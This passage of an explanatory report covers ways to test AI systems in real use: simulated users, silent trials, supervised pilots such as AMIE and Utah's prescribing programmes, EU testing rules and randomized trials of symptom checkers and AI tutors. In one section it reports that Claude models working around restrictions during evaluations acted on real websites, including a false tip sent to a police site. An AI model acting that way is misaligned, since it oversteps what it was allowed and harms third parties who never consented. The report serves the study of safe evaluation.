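A better model does not reliably make a better simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on a general ranking of chatbots correlated with realism only within OpenAI's GPT series. In a first attempt on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, telling the simulator how people behave did not work either. Some features moved closer to the human figures, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

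Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones in 16 kinds of chatbot use, and concludes that simulation may give too favourable a picture of what chatbots can do. Its method matters because judges who read one simulated conversation at a time may find each one realistic and miss that they are all alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) covers 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. It reports a large gap, which was partly reduced by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

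Automatic quality ratings are a poor check on realism. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for users in a reference set. The researchers attribute the difference partly to longer conversations and partly to the simulated users being more cooperative and wordy, which the model rated more highly. A realistic customer who types a few words and leaves would score badly.

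### Where simulation is useful

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes both easy and hard ones. They say testers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. They also advise testers to keep simulators from revealing everything at once, to use one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to check it, and to report behaviour, task results and ratings separately. If several different simulators produce the same result, it is less likely to depend on the behaviour of one model, but this does not show how well people would do.

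Simulation is most clearly useful for finding faults, since a fault that appears with a patient, polite and well-informed simulated customer will probably trouble real customers too. It also suits situations in which it would be unethical to put real people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The simulated users were teenagers and adults in situations that could bring out helpful or harmful behaviour from the models. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations, and experts agreed with the automatic judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The benchmark tests whether a model misbehaved in the conversation, but not how the conversation would have affected a real person.

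Testers can also combine a small human sample with a large simulated one, a method known as prediction-powered inference. Suppose that people succeed with the billing assistant on 64 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval is about 9 points either way. The tester runs simulated customers on the same 100 tasks and on 400 others, and they succeed 78% of the time on both sets. Subtracting the 14-point gap found on the first set from the result on the second also gives 64%. The gain in precision depends on whether the simulator and the people succeed on the same tasks:

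- If the simulator succeeds on every task that a person completes, plus 14 more, the margin shrinks to about 8 points.
- If the two successes are unrelated, it grows to about 13 points, which is worse than using the human results alone.

More careful versions of the method give the simulated results less weight when they predict poorly. This avoids the loss, but the simulated results then add almost nothing.

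A company usually wants to know what effect a change will have, which is harder still to predict. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested language models trained on data from behavioural trials. The models could reproduce the trials' outcomes without learning how the interventions changed them. For the billing assistant, such a model might correctly predict that 60% of customers will pay on time but fail to predict whether a clearer explanation of the late fee would raise that figure.

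### When the test may be too harsh

In these studies, exam questions and cooperative simulators made the models look better than they would be in use. A laboratory test can also make a system look worse than it would be in use. A dispute about ChatGPT Health, the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a test has done so.

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They presented each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. The system had to answer every message with one of four letters: A for staying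 at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers.

In the clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option than D in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). It also recommended a doctor's visit for 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home. It did not underrate the urgency in any of 128 responses to a separate set of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

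The 51.6% comes from 64 responses to only four texts about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health underrated the emergency in 28 of 32 responses (87.5%) to the asthma cases and in 5 of 32 (15.6%) to the diabetic cases. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included. They acknowledge that they do not know whether the problem extends to other conditions.

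Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replied that the format of the test produced much of the result. The instructions forbade clarifying questions and told the system to use only the information in the message. The researchers ran the 60 published texts through six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. On the four emergency texts, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough was:

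| Format | Underrated emergencies |
|---|---|
| Original text and instructions | 17% |
| Original text, free answer | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 50% |
| Rewritten in the same way, one-letter answer | 21% |

All the underrated free answers to the patient-style messages received a C. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not measure them. No letter on the four-letter scale matches that advice, and the judges, which were language models, scored it as C. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe.

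An earlier version of the paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability", partly because models had done better with natural messages on the team's own scenarios. On the asthma scenario in that set, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 trials when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. In the replication with the original texts, however, free answers to natural messages scored slightly worse overall. The team withdrew the general claim that natural conversation prevents the failures, and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

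The narrower claim is convincing, because a rate that moves between 17% and 50% as the format changes is not a dependable estimate of how often a system would fail patients. But the reply does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested related models through an API rather than the product itself, and the free-answer format, which is most like a chat, gave the worst score. Whether advice to be seen today counts as an error in the asthma case is a medical judgement, and their reviewing physician disagreed with the original answer.

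Neither team observed a patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient, since real people leave out symptoms and misapply advice, as Bean's participants did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real patient can also answer questions. In their replication, 37% of the free answers included at least one question, and 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. They propose a test with several turns in which the patient's answers are written in advance. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues used such scripts in their study of first replies and point out that a patient following a fixed script reveals the decisive fact on schedule, even if the model never asks for it. A simulated patient who answers only what the model asks avoids this problem, but again raises the question of whether it answers as a person would.

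## Silent trials and supervised pilots in the place of use

Testers can turn to live cases if they doubt that simulated patients answer as real people would. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases in its place of use, but its output affects no one. In a pilot, a limited number of people use the system for real, with supervision and rules for when to stop the pilot.

### How a silent trial works

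Suppose that the company's staff still answer billing disputes themselves in the chat window. A silent trial of the assistant, also known as a shadow trial, might last a month and have four steps:

1. Connection: engineers send the assistant every dispute as it arrives, along with the account summary, through the data links it will use after release.
2. Hiding: the assistant writes a reply to each message, and the engineers store it where neither customers nor staff can see it. In a hospital, the output also stays out of the medical record, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026).
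3. Comparison: reviewers compare the stored replies with what staff told the customer and with how the dispute ended.
4. Repair: the team fixes faults in the data, sets the thresholds that control the system's behaviour, and repeats the trial on new disputes.

Connecting the assistant to live data exposes faults that don't appear in a clean test file. Suppose the company adds payments to its account summaries overnight. A customer who pays in the morning and writes in the afternoon will appear not to have paid. In the imaginary profile, 8% of summaries lacked a recent payment, which would affect about 160 of 2,000 disputes in a month. The team could then link the assistant to the payment system or have it ask customers about recent payments.

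The stored replies also help the team set thresholds. Suppose the assistant gives each reply a confidence score and passes the dispute to staff if the score is too low. The team can work out what would have happened at several settings (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Disputes the assistant answers | Wrong answers | Disputes passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,800 | 126 (7%) | 200 |
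| Middle | 1,400 | 42 (3%) | 600 |
| High | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 1,000 |

If staff can handle 700 disputes a month, the middle setting is the strictest one they can keep up with. The team should check that choice on the next month's disputes, because a threshold chosen to suit one set of cases tends to perform better on those cases than on new ones. Hospitals face a similar choice with warning systems, since staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) explains that a silent trial lets hospitals estimate the number of alerts beforehand. They can also use the trial to see how accurate the system is for each group of patients.

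A month-long silent trial may be too short if the outcome takes time to appear or the cases are rare. Silent evaluations of systems that predict which hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

#### What the comparison can miss

The comparison is only as reliable as the record of what happened. *The silent trial*, a paper on this kind of testing in hospitals, uses the example of an AI system that reads ultrasound images of swollen kidneys to find blockages. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that surgery also depends on patients' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines, so the system could disagree with the record and still be right. The billing company's records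 would be unreliable in the same way if an employee waived every late fee to end an argument.

Conversations are harder to test silently than single predictions because the customer is responding to a member of staff rather than the assistant. The company cannot replay last year's conversations with a new assistant for the same reason. If the assistant would have asked for the payment date but the member of staff asked for an invoice number, nobody learns whether the customer would have known the date. Reviewers can judge each hidden reply against the conversation so far, but they cannot tell how a whole conversation with the assistant would have gone.

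Hiding a system's output in a silent trial allows a fairer check of its predictions, because nobody acts on them. Once a hospital's warning system is in use, a nurse may act on a warning that a patient will deteriorate. If the patient then recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm, even if it was correct.

### What published silent trials have measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) searched three databases for studies published from 2015 to 2025, screened 891 articles and included 75. The studies differed widely in terminology, reasons for running a silent trial and what they reported. They overwhelmingly reported technical measures of accuracy, such as the share of warnings that were correct. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on the spot had found, and these checks varied widely in thoroughness.

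Tikhomirov and colleagues also found relatively little discussion of how people would interact with the system or whether the developers had consulted those it would affect. Some teams may have studied users without reporting it, so the review is better evidence of what teams report than of what they do. Still, a hospital that modelled its trials on this literature would learn much more about measuring accuracy than about checking whether a tool fits into a nurse's shift. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a separate review, also describes silent trials as variable and not yet standardised.

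Silent trials had no formal guidelines in February 2026, when Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* appeared. An international consortium called CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is developing them. Its founders argue that hospitals underuse the method. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists uses besides measuring accuracy, including checking whether the system fits the workflow and is fair to local patients, and involving those patients in the evaluation. McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, mainly because a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

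Because the output is hidden, even a broader silent trial would not show whether people would trust, ignore or misread it, or let it change their decisions. Testers can still measure how long results take to arrive, or show old output to a few nurses and ask what they would have done with it. A silent trial of the billing assistant could measure how often its replies are right, given what customers tell the staff, but not how many customers would then pay the right amount.

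### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google tested an eye-screening system in Thailand, in one of the first published studies of how clinics use such a system in patient care. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only around 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and the results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

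For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics over eight months. They found several conditions that the accuracy figure did not reflect:

- Lighting: it varied between clinics, and nurses often took photographs in poor light.
- Pace: nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, which left little time to retake a bad image.
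- Image quality: the developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images.
- Internet connection: the system had to upload each image for processing, and slow connections in several clinics caused delays. One nurse said that her clinic had managed only ten patients in its first two hours.
- Travel: patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off.

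Rejecting blurred images was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that fewer images got an immediate answer. If the system rejects 21% of images and is correct on 90% of the rest, only 71% of all images (0.79 × 0.90) get a correct answer on the spot. A laboratory test with only good images would show 90% accuracy.

A silent trial could have revealed the rejected images and slow uploads before any patient was affected. It would not have shown how nurses felt about sending a patient on a long journey when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could mean hardship, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Others lost time retaking or editing images. Some had better experiences. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

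During the study, the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient with an unusable image and had eye specialists review the image with the patient's records first (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without any change to the model.

The later paper *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2022) analysed 7,651 patients whom nine Thai primary care sites had screened with the system between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. The system found 91.4% of cases and the specialists found 84.8%. Clinics referred 31.5% of all patients, including those with unusable images or poor vision, so accuracy alone is a poor guide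 to how many people had to travel. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues also advised screening programmes to take working conditions and workflows into account.

Google later licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand. By then, according to Google, the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Jackie Wang's *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (February 2025) announced a plan to provide about a million screenings in poorly served Thai communities over ten years, at no direct cost to patients. The project continued after the field study, which gave Google a chance to fix the procedure while only 11 clinics had to change.

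### A pilot with a doctor watching every conversation

The Thai nurses could catch the system's mistakes before they reached the patient. A chatbot talks to patients directly, so a pilot needs another way to catch them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026), a doctor watched every conversation.

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. In earlier studies with actors as patients, it had matched or beaten primary care doctors on diagnosis. A later study tested it with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE about their problem. AMIE asked questions, listed possible diagnoses, and suggested topics to raise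 with the doctor. The doctor received a transcript and a summary before the visit.

A physician watched each chat live through a video call and screen sharing, with the physician's own camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the conversation if:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others;
- the patient showed significant distress related to the AI;
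- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to end the session.

After the chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment while hospital staff reviewed all the data. The staff found no reason to change the protocol, and the researchers continued until 100 patients had completed a chat.

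#### What the researchers found

The physicians did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but three times they spoke to the patient about something in the chat. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for giving a future date for a past operation.

Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks after the visits, three doctors reviewed the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each, without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and at the top in 55.

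Other doctors then rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and of the clinic's doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's plans were for research only, so no patient or clinic doctor saw them.

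This comparison could be biased in either direction. The clinic's doctors had more information than AMIE, because they could examine patients and read their records as well as AMIE's transcript. But the transcript included AMIE's list of diagnoses, which may have influenced theirs. In 52 cases the final diagnosis was not based on a diagnostic test, so AMIE could have been scored as correct partly because a doctor had accepted its suggestion. The raters also guessed which output came from AMIE in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, so the blinding was only partly effective.

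#### Who was missing

The researchers recruited from a practice that scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. They excluded patients who were under 18, were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, or did not have English as their main language. They also excluded anyone without a computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. Clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

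The results therefore apply to adults who have a computer and one non-urgent complaint. None of the 100 patients needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send someone with a heart attack to hospital. Of the 114 patients who began a session, 14 did not complete the study, mostly because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. Two of them turned out during the chat to belong to an excluded group, because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. A company that plans to keep certain users away from its chatbot should expect some of them to get through.

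A hundred conversations without a stop is encouraging but limited evidence. If 3% of conversations needed a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 50 conversations, the researchers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but each version was tested in only about half the conversations.

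The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE first, so it cannot show whether AMIE made visits better, shorter or safer. Clinic doctors who had been able to read the transcript called it helpful in 75% of their 44 surveys, and in 57% they said that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. These are the doctors' opinions, and measuring the effect would require a comparison group. In another 16 surveys, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript before the visit, a problem that a laboratory test of AMIE would not have revealed.

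Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful and more trusting than they would be alone at home. Even so, fewer than half thought that AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Actors in the earlier studies had rated it higher on trust.

### Releasing a system in stages

Watching every conversation is too expensive to continue for long, so a company can reduce supervision in stages as it gathers evidence that the system makes few mistakes.

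Utah's latest prescribing pilot works this way. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
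| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake could do. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical harm from the system's output, and the company may not suggest that the state endorses its product.

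The cautious order makes sense, but the number of cases reviewed limits what each stage can reveal. Suppose the AI would choose a harmful treatment for one patient in 200. The chance that this never happens is about 61% among the first 100 patients (0.995¹⁰⁰) and about 8% among the first 500. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the second stage, when a physician can spot a mistake only after the prescription has gone out. In the third stage, a physician who checked a tenth of cases would see about a tenth of the mistakes.

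#### Results from an earlier Utah pilot

Utah had already tried staged release with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

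The 91% is the more useful figure because a second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, which could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could miss facts it had not asked about. They may also have leaned towards its recommendation, as the physicians in the experiment on skin conditions did. Utah has started an independent review.

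In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal. Physicians agreed with 69% of its decisions to pass a case to a clinician and called the rest overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might save patients time, but the 91% figure would no longer apply to the retuned system.

Doctors objected to the pilot. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the programme. State officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

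That answers the objection only for the first stage. The officials wrote that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before supervision loosens, and that they can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, but their letter gives no figure for either standard. The board had also complained that it learned of the pilot only after it started. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

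### EU rules on testing in real-world conditions

Utah negotiates the terms of each pilot with the company. The European Union has general rules in its AI Act, which it passed in 2024. Article 60 of the Act covers tests outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises a company's development work. It applies to systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of what they do, such as choosing job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A company that wants to test one in real-world conditions must, with some exceptions for policing and border control:

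- send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval, which in most countries the company may assume after 30 days without an answer;
- register the test in an EU database;
- finish within six months, or within twelve if it explains the need for an extension;
- obtain informed consent from participants, who can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted;
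- protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability;
- have qualified people oversee the test;
- make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's recommendations and decisions;
- report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it cannot deal with the cause at once.

The 2026 amendments to the Act grew out of a European Commission proposal from November 2025 to open the same route to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Companies with such products should work from the amended text, since the 2024 version of Article 60 did not cover these products.

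The billing assistant probably falls outside these rules, because answering questions about bills is not on the high-risk list. An assistant that judged customers' creditworthiness would be covered. Most of the conditions would still suit a billing pilot, especially the one about reversing decisions, because staff should be able to cancel a wrong late fee before it leads to disconnection.

### When a test reaches people outside it

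Consent and supervision protect the people who take part in a test, but a test on live systems can also affect people who have never heard of it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that, during evaluations and everyday internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

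Fortune reported that during an evaluation in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police did not hear about it for two months and called the delay unacceptable. An evaluation like this is as realistic as a supervised pilot but lacks its protections. The police had not agreed to take part, and nobody who could have stopped the submission was watching.

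Developers can replace live sites with copies, but copies are less realistic, and a model may be more likely to recognize the test. They can also ask a site's owner for permission, or let the system read live data while blocking anything that would change it. If the billing assistant could issue refunds, the company could let it read real accounts and record each refund it attempts without paying it out. Reviewers would then catch a refund to the wrong customer, but they would not learn what the assistant does when the payment system rejects a refund and the customer is still waiting.

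## Randomized trials in everyday use

The pilot of Google's chatbot AMIE could not show whether AMIE improved patients' visits, because every patient used it. A randomized field trial adds the missing comparison. Real users bring their own tasks, and researchers randomly choose who gets the system or which version each user gets. The researchers then measure an outcome that matters to the users, such as a settled bill or an exam result.

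Experiments on set tasks also assign people at random, but Bean's participants read about someone else's headache, while patients in a field trial have their own symptoms. A field trial also shows whether people use the system when nobody requires them to. Researchers in a field trial have no correct answers set in advance, so they have to judge success by later results such as a doctor's diagnosis or a test score, which can be wrong or missing.

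### How chance assignment works in the field

Without random assignment, motivated users can make a system look better than it is. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all, a gain that would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the pupils who practised more may have been more motivated, and might have done just as well without Goblins.

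Suppose the company wants to know whether its billing assistant settles disputes better than its staff do. It takes 2,000 customers with a dispute, offers the assistant to 1,000 chosen at random, and sends the other 1,000 to staff as before. A month later, 74% of the first group and 70% of the second have paid the right amount without having to write again.

Perhaps only 400 of the first 1,000 used the assistant, and the rest asked for a human. The company should still compare all 1,000 with the other 1,000, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. The 400 chose the assistant themselves and may have had easier disputes, so comparing them with everyone else would bring back the problem with Goblins. If the offer changed nothing for the 600 who declined it, the whole difference comes from the 400:

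effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share who used the system = 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points

The 95% margin of error on the 4-point difference is also about 4 points, so the company would need a few more months of disputes to be confident that the assistant helped.

Assigning customers one by one can fail if the two groups affect each other. Each customer who uses the assistant shortens the queue for staff, so the comparison group gets faster service than it would have had without the trial. In a school, a pupil with an AI tutor may help a classmate who has none. Researchers therefore often assign whole sites, such as classrooms or clinics. People at the same site tend to resemble each other, which makes each of them less informative. The loss is:

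design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people at each site, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sites. With 37 people per site and a ρ of 0.15, the design effect is 6.4. A trial with 1,763 people would be about as precise as one that assigned 275 people individually.

### SymptomAI

Bean and colleagues found that people often leave out facts that a medical chatbot needs. Google's *SymptomAI* tested whether a chatbot does better if it asks for them. Google invited users of the Fitbit health app in the United States through a notification in the app, and paid them nothing. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 40,000 people enrolled and 13,917 completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms. Chance decided which of five versions they talked to:

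- Base: Gemini 2.0 Flash with instructions only to stick to health and list possible diagnoses. The user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot.
- Fixed questions: the agent asked standard questions from medical history-taking, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse, whatever the user had already said.
- Flexible questions: the agent covered the same ground in its own words and could drop questions that did not apply.
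- Dynamic with live updates: the agent chose its own questions and gave a new list of possible diagnoses at every turn.
- Dynamic with final output: the agent chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end.

Afterwards, the app asked participants whether a healthcare provider had diagnosed them. Those who had not yet seen one got a reminder two weeks later. In all, 1,228 people reported a diagnosis that Google could use, and three family doctors reviewed 517 of these cases. For each case, two of the doctors read the transcript with the agent's suggestions removed and listed five possible diagnoses. The third doctor ranked their lists and the agent's without knowing who had written which, then saw the patient's reported diagnosis and checked which lists contained it.

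The four versions that asked users for information were on average 27.57% more accurate than the base version. The two versions with standard questions were right in 77.51% of cases and the two dynamic versions in 72.07%, a gap that could be due to chance. If the 27.57% is a relative gain, the base version was right about 59% of the time, and if it is in percentage points, about 47%. Either way, whether the agent asked questions mattered more than which ones it asked. This is good evidence for Bean's explanation because the users had real symptoms and Google assigned them to the versions at random.

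The agent also did better than the doctors. The third doctor ranked the agent's list first in over half of the cases, compared with the one third expected by chance, and the agent's list contained the reported diagnosis more often. But the doctors had to work from a conversation that the agent had led, and they might have asked for different facts. The test measured how well they could diagnose from a transcript, which is a small part of what doctors do.

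#### What the trial leaves open

The participants reported their own diagnoses and may have misremembered them, and their doctors may have been wrong. Some people already had a diagnosis when they opened the chat, and someone who knows she has gout will probably describe its symptoms well.

Only 9% of those who completed a conversation reported a usable diagnosis. Google found that this group differed little from the rest in age, sex and weight. It also collected symptoms and diagnoses from 1,509 members of a general survey panel. The agent's accuracy was 72.6% for the panel and 77.7% for the Fitbit group. This check is limited because the panel members entered their symptoms in a structured survey.

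A less obvious problem is that Google chose which conversations to score after the versions had been randomly assigned. It dropped conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words in total or which a language model judged to contain too little information. People write more when an agent asks them questions, so this filter probably removed more of the worst conversations from the base version and made it look better than it was. But long interviews may have driven away impatient users, who would then be missing from the results for the other four versions.

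The trial measured the AI's diagnoses, not what users did with them. Bean's experiment showed that a better list of diagnoses does not guarantee a better decision. Because every participant used some version of the agent, the trial can help Google choose between versions, but it cannot show whether any of them is better for a patient than a search engine or a call to a clinic.

### Three trials of AI tutors

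Trials of AI tutors have also measured what happened to the users. Three from 2026 report a clear gain, a small gain and a loss. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) covers remedial mathematics in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) covers undergraduates at the University of Maryland.

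| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | Pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Chance assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grades in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks per classroom | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the tutor |
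| Teacher's part | Designed and led each lesson | Supervised individual practice | Chose the course materials and settings |
| Use of the tutor | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | Half the pupils messaged it on a third of practice days or fewer | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Outcome | Test by an outside firm | The district's regular test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 |

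These effects would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th in Sierra Leone, the 53rd in Tennessee and the 36th in Maryland.

#### Sierra Leone

The Sierra Leone trial tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app meant to lead pupils towards an answer without simply giving it. In half of their mathematics lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, led a class discussion and summed up. Pupils seldom just asked for answers, and Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages.

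The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, based on typical progress in poorer countries, but by the same conversion the interval runs from about two months to about three years. The interval is this wide because the trial randomized only 48 classrooms, a situation similar to the design-effect example above.

Stronger pupils gained more. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil started ahead. On that estimate, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

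Google makes the product and ran the trial, but it published its analysis plan beforehand and hired another organization, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and give the tests. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

#### Tennessee

The Tennessee pupils practised on the Khan Academy website during daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and would not give them the answer. Nearly all pupils (96%) tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

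Pupils in the chosen grades practiced about 30 minutes more a week on Khan Academy, and Oreopoulos and Low think this practice probably produced most of the gain. Other research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor suggests similar gains per hour. The trial cannot separate the website's effect from the tutor's, because the chosen grades got both together.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes a different figure from the trial, the 0.14 standard deviations that the researchers estimate for a full year of active participation. That figure is fair for a school that can keep pupils in the sessions, but it still measures the website and the tutor together. A school deciding whether to buy the programme should also look at the smaller figure, because it includes pupils who took part only some of the time. At about $15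 per pupil per year, even a small gain may be worth the money.

#### Maryland

The university's provost asked for the Maryland trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor chose. Fifteen of the 30 instructors added it to their courses in autumn 2025.

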